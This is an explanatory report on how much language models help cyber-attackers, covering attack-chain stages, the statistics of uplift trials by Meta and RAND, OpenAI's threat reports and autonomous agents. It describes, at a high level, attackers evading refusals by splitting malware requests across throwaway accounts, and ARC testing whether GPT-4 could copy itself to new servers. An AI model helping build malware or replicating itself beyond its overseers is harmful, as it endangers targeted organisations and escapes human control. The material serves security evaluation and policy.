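# How Much Language Models Help Cyber-Attackers, and the Case for Monitoring Them Early

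## What "limited help to attackers" means and how it is measured

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and write prose and code on request. They can explain unfamiliar software, find errors and write scripts, which helps programmers but also people who break into computers for money, espionage or sabotage. Developers and governments therefore try to judge how much a given model helps attackers, and use that judgement to help decide who may use the model and under what restrictions.

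In 2024 and 2025, the usual answer to how much language models help cyber-attackers was "not much". OpenAI, for example, wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks beyond what public tools without AI already allowed. The meaning of such a statement depends on which part of an attack it refers to, who the attacker is, what the attacker could have done anyway, and in what respect the help is limited.

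### The attack chain

A break-in at an organisation usually takes several steps, and security specialists call the sequence from first reconnaissance to the attacker's goal an attack chain. A widely used version from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker learns what systems the target runs, who works there and which known flaws might apply. In weaponization, the attacker prepares tools, such as malicious software (malware) or a convincing false identity. Delivery gets the tool to the target, often through an email that tricks an employee. In exploitation, the attacker uses a flaw to gain access; the working code or procedure that does this is called an exploit. Installation gives the attacker lasting access, and command and control provides a channel for steering the compromised machines from outside. In the last stage, actions on objectives,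 the attacker carries out the goal of the attack, such as copying documents or locking files for ransom.

A model might help at any of these. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber-attacks and finds examples all along the chain. Attackers looked up published flaws and the staff of target organisations, asked for help with malicious scripts, polished fraudulent business emails, and tried to find sensitive documents in large stores of data. Because these are records of attempts, they show where attackers wanted help but provide little evidence of how much they got.

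How much a model's help matters depends on the stage of the attack. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call a stage a bottleneck if the time, money or expertise it takes seriously hinders the attacker. For example, finding a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, can take an expert months. A group that already writes persuasive emails and lacks only an exploit gains almost nothing from a model that writes better emails, but a great deal from one that finds the flaw.

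The attacker's skill matters too. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, made both points in a January 2024 forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It graded the help it expected AI to give over the following two years on a scale that rises from "minimal" to "moderate", "uplift" and "significant uplift". In its table, lateral movement means spreading from one machine to others inside a network, and exfiltration means copying data out.

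| Step | Highly capable states | Capable states and organised crime | Novices and opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

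The spread across the fifteen cells is a reason to be wary of any one-word verdict on all of them, even though the forecast period has ended and the models have changed greatly.

### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with a model than with the tools and information available without it. What the same attacker could do without the model is the baseline. For success rates the definition is a subtraction:

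uplift = success rate with the model − success rate at the baseline

In an invented example, a thousand novices try to break into a practice system using search engines and free software, and 10% of them succeed. Another thousand, equally skilled, also have a language model, and 15% succeed. The uplift is 5 percentage points. It is equally true that the model raised the number of successful attackers by half, from 100 to 150, and that a third of the successful attackers in the second group would have failed without it. Whether this help is "limited" depends on how many people are trying and how much damage each success does.

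An experiment can also miss an effect of this size. Suppose each group has 80 people and the results come out exactly as expected, with 8 successes without the model and 12 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift then runs from about −5 to +15 percentage points, so the experimenters would have to report no statistically significant uplift, even though the model raised success by half. They would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small trial that finds no significant uplift therefore does not show that the model provides none.

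The measured uplift also depends on the baseline, even if the model stays the same. If the comparison group had only a textbook and 3% of them succeeded, the uplift in the example would be 12 points. If they had last year's model and 14% succeeded, it would be 1 point. Repeatedly comparing each new model with the previous one can mislead testers, because each increase can look small while the total uplift over having no model keeps growing. OpenAI's 2024 statement did name its baseline, which was public tools without AI.

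Uplift also depends on which attacker is used as the baseline. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the safety policies of twelve leading AI developers and finds little agreement on this. Magic, which develops coding models, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Other companies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining those terms, and some describe no attacker at all. Two developers could therefore test the same model and both report low uplift while assuming quite different attackers.

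### Four senses of "limited"

Someone who says that a model gives attackers limited help may mean any of four things.

The claim that a language model gives attackers limited help may be about novelty, meaning that the model makes no new kind of attack possible. The NCSC expected this in May 2025, when it wrote in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that AI would enhance existing techniques and was unlikely to create new ones. The claim may instead be about success (people with the model break in about as often as people without it), speed and cost (an attack takes roughly as much time and money as before), or harm (few recorded losses trace back to the model).

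A model can help attackers work faster without making each attempt more likely to succeed. If it leaves the thousand novices' success rate at 10% but cuts the time for each attempt from ten days to five, uplift in success is zero. But each novice can make twice as many attempts in a year, and so can expect twice as many break-ins. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. They concluded that the models of early 2025 mainly added speed and scale, which a reader could fairly call either limited or substantial help.

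The attacks of autumn 2026 are a real example of the same split. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that their AI tools gave them nothing an ordinary attacker lacked, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The help was limited if measured by novelty. But the agency also said that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. For an organisation that takes three weeks to install a security update, those changes matter more than novelty.

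Recorded harm matches the other three least closely. A model may be able to do serious damage before anyone has used it that way, and victims may not notice an intrusion for months or may never learn that AI played a part. Conversely, a model that helps each attacker very little can contribute to large losses if very many attackers use it.

### The kinds of evidence

Judgements about uplift rest on five main kinds of evidence, and they answer different questions.

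In expert red-teaming, a developer or government asks specialists to act as attackers and see what help they can get from a model. They notice partial help and unusual strengths that a fixed test would miss. Their findings measure uplift only if someone also tests how they do without the model. Zhang notes that the results also depend on who the experts are and what resources they have.

Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) are security puzzles in which the solver finds and exploits a weakness in a target system, and proves it by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its tasks into levels from technical non-expert to expert. Testers can run hundreds of CTFs and compare models over time, which makes CTFs useful for testing whether a model has a particular skill, but they cannot show that it can combine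 such skills to attack a real organisation. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* lists the shortcomings of CTFs as a lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring.

Cyber ranges partly address that. A range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry an attack through from initial access to a final goal. Success shows that the model can sustain a long operation and recover from mistakes. But ranges have mostly been undefended. AISI wrote in 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that AISI's newer and harder range, Zero Energy, added automated protection on the machines but still had no security team watching. A range result therefore does not show whether the model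 would get past people who are looking for it.

Only trials with human participants measure uplift directly, by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model and comparing the two groups. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with 157 people for the research organisation RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They found that differences in how many people completed an attack were generally not statistically significant. Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on success for those people, with those models. It could not rule out a modest effect, for the reason the invented example gives, and it did not settle whether AI made novices faster. Trials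 are also slow. This one ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and stronger models were available by the time RAND published it in May.

Finally, there are records of real misuse, drawn from accounts that developers have closed and incidents that victims and investigators have reported. These records are the only evidence of what attackers actually do, but they have no comparison group, so they cannot show what the same attackers would have managed without a model. They also include only the misuse that somebody noticed. Misuse of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, is especially likely to be missed because the developer cannot see how people use them.

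### Assistance, autonomy and safeguards

A test can measure how well a model helps a person attack or how well it attacks by itself. In an assisted attack, a person asks the model questions, reads the answers and carries out the steps. In an autonomous attack, the model works as an agent that runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step without a person directing each one. To do this, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act.

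A second RAND study shows that the difference can be very large. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused the challenges from the human trial, where participants had up to eight hours and a chatbot, and almost none solved the harder ones. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that anyone can install, with simple instructions that contained no real cyber knowledge. It solved each of them in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The agent ran on newer models than the participants had used, so the comparison mixes the effect of better models with the effect of removing the human from the loop. Which of the two helped more hardly matters to a would-be attacker. The definition of uplift still applies if we count the person who starts the agent as the attacker, because a novice's chance of success on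 the harder challenges rose from close to zero to close to certain. A trial that gave people only a chatbot would have missed this increase.

The other distinction is between a model and the product that the public can buy, which includes safeguards such as refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring. The trial by Aguirre and colleagues tested models with safeguards on. Half of the participants who had AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. By contrast, AISI switched off the cyber safeguards when it tested two OpenAI models on Zero Energy in December 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Testing without safeguards shows what an attacker would have if the protections failed or if an equally capable model became freely downloadable,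 while testing the product shows what an ordinary customer can get today.

As of early December 2026, the strongest models can break into a hardened test network without human help. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading this as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The NCSC received more reports of real attacks using AI in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Most of what investigators have described so far is attackers using AI to exploit already known weaknesses more quickly and cheaply.

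## OpenAI's 2024 finding that GPT-4 added little

On 14 February 2024 OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts of five hacking groups with ties to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. In the announcement, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave attackers only limited, incremental help. Security researchers at its partner Microsoft had helped to find the accounts, and Microsoft published a companion article the same day.

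### What the five groups asked for

The groups mostly looked up public information, translated texts, checked code for errors and did basic coding tasks. The table combines OpenAI's list with the fuller profiles in Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). Phishing means sending messages that trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file.

| Group | Government | What it used the models for |
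|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Researching companies and security tools, debugging code, writing scripts, translating, drafting likely phishing messages |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers, looking up intelligence agencies and other hacking groups, fixing code, asking how programs can hide on a computer |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Getting help with app and web code, drafting phishing emails, asking how malware avoids detection |
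| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding defence experts and think tanks, understanding published flaws, writing basic scripts, drafting likely phishing messages |
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Researching satellite communications and radar imaging, writing basic scripts |

Most of these requests belong to the early stages of the attack chain, and some resembled ordinary office work. Crimson Sandstorm's emails included one that purported to come from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. Emerald Sleet asked about a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool, which had been publicly known since 2022. A few requests concerned what an attacker does after getting in. Charcoal Typhoon, for example, sought commands that give deeper access to a system. Neither company reported any group using a model to find a new flaw. Microsoft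 thought that several of the groups were still exploring what the technology could do, and compared Salmon Typhoon's queries to the use of a search engine.

### The two supports for the verdict

OpenAI wrote that earlier tests by outside security experts had found GPT-4's help to be limited and incremental, and that the groups' activities were consistent with those tests. The finding therefore came from the tests, and the groups' activities are only weak evidence for it. Attackers would probably use GPT-4 to translate papers and debug scripts whether it were nearly useless to them or very useful and they had only just begun to try it.

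Microsoft reported that it had not yet seen "particularly novel or unique" techniques and had found no significant attacks that used the models it was watching closely. Neither finding shows whether the models made the groups faster or more successful.

The finding therefore depends mostly on the expert tests. OpenAI described them in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document released with the model in March 2023. The company had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields ranging from fairness to nuclear risks. Some were cybersecurity specialists, and the account of their work takes up little more than a page.

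The specialists examined GPT-4's ability to find and exploit software flaws and its ability to help with social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping an attack. GPT-4 could explain some flaws if the program's source code was short enough to fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It did poorly at building exploits for the flaws that it or the testers had identified. In social engineering, it struggled to list suitable targets or use recent information. Once a tester supplied background on the target, however, it drafted realistic messages, and one tester used it to write phishing emails aimed at a company's employees.

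OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting flaws or moving through a network, and that it was worse than those tools at finding new flaws. But OpenAI also noted that GPT-4 could speed up some parts of an operation, such as summarizing stolen data, and that it continued a trend towards lowering the cost of certain steps in an attack. "Limited, incremental" is a fair summary of GPT-4's effect on what attackers can do, but it describes the effect on the cost of an attack less well.

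These findings are hard to judge because OpenAI published so little about how the specialists reached them. The cybersecurity section omits the number of testers, tasks and hours, the success rates, and which of several versions of GPT-4 the testers used. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools, but reported no measurements of how the testers did with those tools alone. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, by contrast, testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research. That is a rough measurement of uplift, and OpenAI reported nothing similar for hacking. The company cautioned that its expert testing was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

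The findings were also almost a year old by February 2024. OpenAI had partly attributed GPT-4's weakness in cyber operations to its small context window, and in November 2023 it released GPT-4 Turbo, which could process far more text. OpenAI mentioned no new tests in the February announcement.

### "Stay ahead" and the four-part response

OpenAI called its models' present abilities limited and added in the same sentence, "we believe it's important to stay ahead of significant and evolving threats." It then described a four-part response.

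First, OpenAI would monitor its service for state-affiliated groups and act against them, for example by disabling accounts. Its investigators would use the company's own models to pursue leads and study how the groups behaved. Second, it would exchange information with other companies. Microsoft also promised to notify other AI providers when it saw a known attacker using their services. Third, OpenAI would learn from misuse and adjust its safeguards, reasoning that what the most sophisticated groups do now may show what many others will do later. Fourth, it would report publicly on the misuse it found. OpenAI conceded that it could not stop every instance of misuse.

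The recommendation to monitor holds even if the finding was wrong, because monitoring was needed even more if GPT-4 helped attackers more than the experts found. An error would have mattered more to readers who took the finding alone as a reason to worry less, so the strength of the evidence behind it matters to them.

### How far the evidence reached

The observed activity came from a selected group of attackers. Microsoft identified computers and addresses that known groups were using and passed the information to OpenAI, which looked for matching accounts. This search could easily miss a group that nobody was tracking, a group that kept its ChatGPT accounts apart from its other equipment, or anyone using another company's model or an open-weight model on their own machines. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups and described the five as a sample, chosen to illustrate techniques that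 defenders should watch for. The sample probably favoured interesting cases over dull ones, which somewhat supports the finding that GPT-4 added little, but it provides no evidence about the attackers that the search missed.

The five attackers whose accounts OpenAI closed were also professionals, the kind with least to gain from a model. Forest Blizzard, for example, is a unit of Russian military intelligence with skilled staff and its own tools. A model that adds nothing to its abilities might still add a good deal to a beginner's, yet OpenAI's conclusion was about attackers in general.

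The activity logs are also an imperfect measure of GPT-4's abilities because people ask a model for what they think it can do. Someone who regards a chatbot as a better search engine will use it to search, and the logs will show searches even if the model could have done more. OpenAI's safeguards affect the logs too. According to Microsoft, Salmon Typhoon asked for help with code that might have been malicious, and the model declined.

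Finally, OpenAI had judged GPT-4 largely as a chatbot. The security specialists reported on how well it explained, summarized and drafted for a person who would do the rest. OpenAI described one exception elsewhere in the system card. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such an agent could make money, copy itself to new servers and keep itself running, and one test task was a phishing attack on a particular person. The agent was ineffective. But ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for these tasks) and did not have the final version, which had a longer context window and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to repeat the work with fine-tuning and the final version before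 anyone could judge reliably.

In spring 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois placed GPT-4 in a scaffold and gave it descriptions of known security flaws, and it carried out exploits by itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT can craft attacks based on chip vulnerabilities*. They estimated that the agent was 2.8 times cheaper than a human expert paid $50 an hour. The flaws were already public, so the experiment does not contradict the finding that GPT-4 was poor at discovering new ones. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that GPT-4 was poor at building exploits, and the scaffold is a likely reason for the difference.

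OpenAI was probably right that GPT-4 added little for a well-equipped state group using it as a chatbot, but it had very little evidence about how much GPT-4 could help less skilled attackers who used it as an agent.

### How the wording changed

OpenAI kept its promise to report publicly, and its later reports repeat the 2024 verdict with some changes that are easy to miss.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described ten operations, two of which involved hacking. In one, a Russian-speaking programmer used ChatGPT to develop malware that stole passwords, and hid it in a fake copy of a popular add-on for video games. OpenAI called the malware's capabilities "not particularly novel" and saw no sign that it had spread widely. The programmer used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned that account for a new one. The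 help in any one conversation would have looked trivial, although together the conversations contributed to working malware. OpenAI's systems connected the accounts, and the company that hosted the malicious code took it down.

The other hacking case concerned accounts linked to two Chinese groups, Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them novel capabilities they could not have obtained from "multiple publicly available resources". In 2024 OpenAI had compared its models with public tools that did not use AI. The 2025 phrase does not exclude AI, and by then the public resources included capable open-weight models. Some of the banned users were setting up models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on their own machines. The 2025 finding could therefore be true even if OpenAI's models made the groups much more capable than they would have been without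 any AI.

The same report contains an early sign of the move from chatbots to agents. One user was researching how to automate penetration testing (authorized attacks that check an organization's defences) by having a model read the results of each step and propose the next.

OpenAI issued its firmest denial in October 2025, in an update titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The update covered three hacking cases, with operators who wrote in Russian, Korean and Chinese. OpenAI said it had found "no evidence of new tactics" and no sign that its models had provided "novel offensive capabilities", and it repeated the point about capabilities in each case. On its summary page, OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

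Moving faster still benefits attackers, and the update describes how. The Chinese-language operators, who targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry among others, sought what OpenAI called "incremental efficiency". They probably made fewer language errors in their phishing emails, wrote routine code sooner and recovered more quickly when something failed. The update used "incremental" to describe how much time the models saved attackers, whereas in 2024 OpenAI had used it to describe what the models could do for them. OpenAI's claim about capability had also narrowed to whether the capabilities were new.

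OpenAI could also see only part of what the attackers did. Its models refused openly malicious requests, so the Russian-speaking operators asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI could not verify what happened after that. It also noted that attackers increasingly used several companies' models, and that an influence operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to people OpenAI had banned the year before. The findings of "no evidence" in these reports therefore cover only the work that passed through ChatGPT.

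Microsoft's 2024 article listed nine ways attackers might use language models, some observed and some only possible, and OpenAI later used similar labels for its own cases. None of Microsoft's five profiles included the label for developing hacking tools or the one for crafting payloads, the parts of malware that do the harm. Both labels appear in OpenAI's June 2025 report, and payload crafting appears again in October. The comparison is rough because the groups differ, analysts choose the labels, and Charcoal Typhoon had already asked for some help with tools. Even so, the work attackers brought to the models seems to have moved closer to the attack itself, while the verdict on novelty stayed the same.

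The executive summary of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) no longer makes any statement about cyber capability. The report's seven case studies cover two scams, a suspected attempt to recruit American officials and analysts, and four covert influence operations, which use fake accounts and articles to sway public opinion. None involves malware or a break-in. One case shows how little a refusal may reveal about what a user does next. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT only because the user later returned for help editing status reports.

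The reports that followed covered similar subjects. OpenAI's June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, dealt with two Chinese campaigns and did not discuss hacking. In August, OpenAI acted against a scam network in Cambodia (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*) and a Russian influence operation (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*). Its October report was about Russian and Iranian influence operations, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

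A report without hacking cases has no reason to give a verdict on hacking, so none of this amounts to a retraction. But a reader who relied on this series would have found the firmest denial in October 2025 and then no update during a year in which the models improved enormously. OpenAI instead released its newer assessment with a product. On 5 November 2026, it gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it had designed to find security flaws and write exploits for them. It rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability and said that it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by malicious hackers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

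## Experiments that compare attackers with and without AI

OpenAI's security specialists judged how much GPT-4 helped attackers, but OpenAI did not report how well the specialists did without it. Several research teams have since made that comparison by setting people hacking tasks and giving a model to only some participants, or to everyone for only part of the time. Meta's trial in 2024 and RAND's in 2025–26 both tested chatbots, and neither ruled out an uplift large enough to matter.

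### Meta's 2024 trial

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 3 405B in July 2024 and could not withdraw it if it turned out to help attackers. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's security tests, which included a trial with 62 employees. Half were experts in offensive security, such as people who had done authorised hacking professionally. The other 31 counted as novices, although they had technical backgrounds and could already use a Linux command line.

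Each person spent an hour attacking each of two practice machines. They could use a search engine throughout, and in the second hour they could also use Llama 3 405B, without safeguards, in a chat window. The model had no connection to the practice machine, so participants copied text back and forth. The researchers divided each attack into four phases: scanning the machine, finding a weakness, using it to get in, and taking full control.

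In the hour with the model, the novices completed 39 of a possible 124 phases, 22% more than the 32 they completed in the hour without it. Novices who reached the same phase in both hours were about nine minutes faster with the model. No novice took full control of a machine in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model and saved less than two minutes per phase.

The researchers checked these differences with a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups reach a milestone. It gave p = 0.34 for novices and p = 0.75 for experts. The novices' p-value means that if the model had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as theirs about a third of the time.

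Wan and colleagues' data are too imprecise to support their description of the uplift as negligible. A rough calculation that treats every completed phase as an independent event gives a 95% confidence interval from 24% fewer phases to 94% more, so the model could have nearly doubled novices' progress. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say more cautiously that the trial could detect only large effects, and that they could not tell whether the novices' gain came from the model, chance or some unmeasured bias.

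The most likely source of bias is that everyone worked without the model first and with it second. The researchers randomly varied which machine each person attacked first, which controlled for any difference in difficulty between the machines but not for the order of the conditions. By the second hour, participants had just practised on a similar machine and might have improved even without the model. They might also have been tired, or rushed if the session ran late. Practice would make the model look more helpful than it was, tiredness would make it look less helpful, and neither can be separated from the model's effect in this trial. If half of the participants had used the model first, these influences would largely have cancelled out.

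The machines were also among the easiest on Hack The Box, the training platform that hosted them, and an hour is a short time for a break-in. The participants' own impressions are weak evidence of how much the model helped. About 71% of the novices felt that they learned faster with it, while one expert said that "the AI is as bad as I am" at such machines. But participants who rated the model highly had hardly improved more than those who did not.

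### RAND's randomised trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's trial of 157 people to learn about less skilled attackers. Aguirre and colleagues gave AI to only half of the participants, so practice and tiredness should affect both groups alike. This avoided the problem with the order of the stages in Meta's study.

The participants with AI used chatbots based on leading 2025 models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They included three complete attack chains of varying difficulty. RAND reported results separately for novices and technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

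| Result with AI, compared with no AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest attack chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| Speed among those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completing the harder attack chains | Almost nobody did, with or without AI | Almost nobody did, with or without AI |

These differences were generally not statistically significant. The harder chains provide the clearest evidence that the chatbots had limits, since even people who knew something about security almost never finished them. But when nearly everyone in both groups fails, completion rates cannot show whether one group got further than the other.

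RAND found that novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Many people who think about breaking into a system presumably give up at the start, so a tool that gets them past the first obstacle could increase the number of attackers even if it makes none of them an expert.

The speed ratios are harder to interpret because they cover only people who finished. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but it doesn't make the finishers comparable. If AI enables some weaker novices to finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed, their slow times count in the AI group, while equally weak novices without AI drop out of the comparison. AI then looks less useful for speed than it is. The bias could run the other way if AI mostly led slow workers to give up.

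Refusals also slowed down half of the AI group, so RAND's result probably understates what people could have done with the same models and no refusals. Meta had avoided this problem by using a model without safeguards.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no uplift"

An uplift of 18 percentage points would be a large effect for novices, so it matters how sure anyone can be of it. The answer depends on how many novices there were and how many succeeded. For a rough estimate, assume that half of the 157 participants were novices, which puts about 39 in each group. Assume also that 30% of them completed the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one such trial to another, is then:

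standard error = √(0.48 × 0.52 / 39 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 39) ≈ 0.109

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate:

18 ± 1.96 × 10.9 ≈ 18 ± 21 percentage points

It therefore runs from about −3 to +39 points. It would run from −8 to +44 if only a third of the participants were novices, and from about 0 to +36 if two thirds were.

The interval includes zero, but an uplift of 36 points fits the data about as well as no uplift, because both are 18 points from the estimate. The most likely value is still 18 points, which in this example means 60% more successful novices. RAND describes its main finding as "limited evidence of uplift", which is easy to misread as evidence that the uplift is small.

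If the true uplift were 18 points, with the same completion rates, a trial with 39 novices in each group would also produce a significant result only about 38% of the time. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 110 novices in each group.

The evidence that AI helps novices more than technical participants is even weaker. RAND suggests that AI may narrow the skill gap, since novices gained 18 percentage points and technical participants 5, but it rightly calls its evidence for this limited. If there were also 39 technical participants in each group, and their completion rates were 50% without AI and 55% with it, the interval for the 13-point difference between the two gains runs from about −18 to +44 points.

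Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the uplift is small enough to accept, rather than whether it is above zero. A developer could set the largest uplift it would tolerate, say 10 points, and require the upper end of the interval to fall below it. RAND's trial would fail that test by a wide margin under the assumptions above. Even if a model gave no help, a trial would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing.

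Few trials come near that size. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of human uplift in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. The median trial had 110 participants. If half the participants get AI and 30% of those without it succeed, a trial with 110 people has an 80% chance of detecting an uplift only if AI raises the success rate by about 26 percentage points or more.

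### Other evidence on who gains

Researchers can learn more from a small trial by counting partial progress. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who rely on code written by others. They divided eight hacking tasks into steps and asked experts to check that each step was feasible. Then 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with code written by AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet.

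Participants with the AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71. The interval excludes zero, so the uplift was statistically significant, even though the trial had fewer participants than Meta's. The trial measured steps completed, so it counted a novice's third step as progress over two. If the researchers had recorded only finished attacks, both results would have counted as failures.

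The evidence is weaker when the same data are analysed task by task. The novices with AI-written code did better in seven of the eight tasks. Che and colleagues estimated a 0.59 probability that a randomly chosen person with the code would outperform a randomly chosen person without it, but the interval of 0.46 to 0.72 includes 0.5, which would mean no effect. They attribute the lack of significance to having only eight tasks. That is plausible, but it also means the result could depend on which eight they chose. The trial is best read as showing a modest uplift for novices, more in progress through an attack than in completed break-ins.

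Among people who attempted tasks both with and without AI, the weaker performers closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers when they used AI. Part of this may be regression to the mean. If the researchers ranked people by how they did without AI, some of those at the bottom would have been merely unlucky and would tend to do better the next time even without AI.

Hacking contests provide far larger samples. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reported on NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. In it, 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams completed at least one, compared with 46% of the human teams. The difference is 27 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 18 to 36, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

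AI may have caused only part of this difference, because the teams chose for themselves whether to use it. Those that connected an agent to the contest may have been more skilled or more committed from the start. Adding more teams would narrow the interval but would not fix this problem. RAND's trial gives a less precise estimate, but AI probably did cause the effect it measured.

The contest results fit the idea that weaker attackers gain more from AI. The AI teams solved 3.2 times as many challenges as the human teams overall, but only 1.69 times as many among the top 5% of teams. The best human team beat the best AI team. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same result in later Hack The Box data, although the AI teams there solved challenges faster.

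In NeuroGrid, the AI teams were slightly slower than the human teams on average, but the top AI teams were several times as fast as the top human teams. The weaker AI teams may have slowly finished challenges that comparable human teams never finished. If so, the average has the same distortion as RAND's speed ratios.

There is also evidence that beginners are less able to use a chatbot well. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 2,299 messages that contestants sent to an AI assistant. Many teams had planned to work alongside the assistant but handed it whole tasks when under pressure. Whether that helped depended strongly on their expertise, because experts wrote better prompts with more technical detail. Beginners may therefore get less help from a chatbot than experts do, even though they may need it more, which could explain some of the weak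 results in Meta's and RAND's trials.

### What happened when an agent replaced the chatbot

In a 2024 test, language models were no more dangerous attacking alone than when helping a person. Wan and colleagues had four models, including Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 Turbo, attack a practice Windows machine in 85 runs. The models were good at scanning the network, but their attempts to run exploits failed. The researchers used a simple scaffold and warned that the models might do more with a better one.

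This had changed by spring 2026. Sperisen and colleagues re-tested the challenges from RAND's trial using Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, and it solved all of them for a total of less than $20. Both models were on general sale, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

An agent could do better than a chatbot even with the same model. A person using a chatbot has to decide what to ask, copy the answer correctly, recognise what went wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful reply. An agent handles these steps itself, so a novice's lack of skill at them no longer interrupts the work. But the re-test also used newer models. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test the older models as agents and the newer ones as chatbots.

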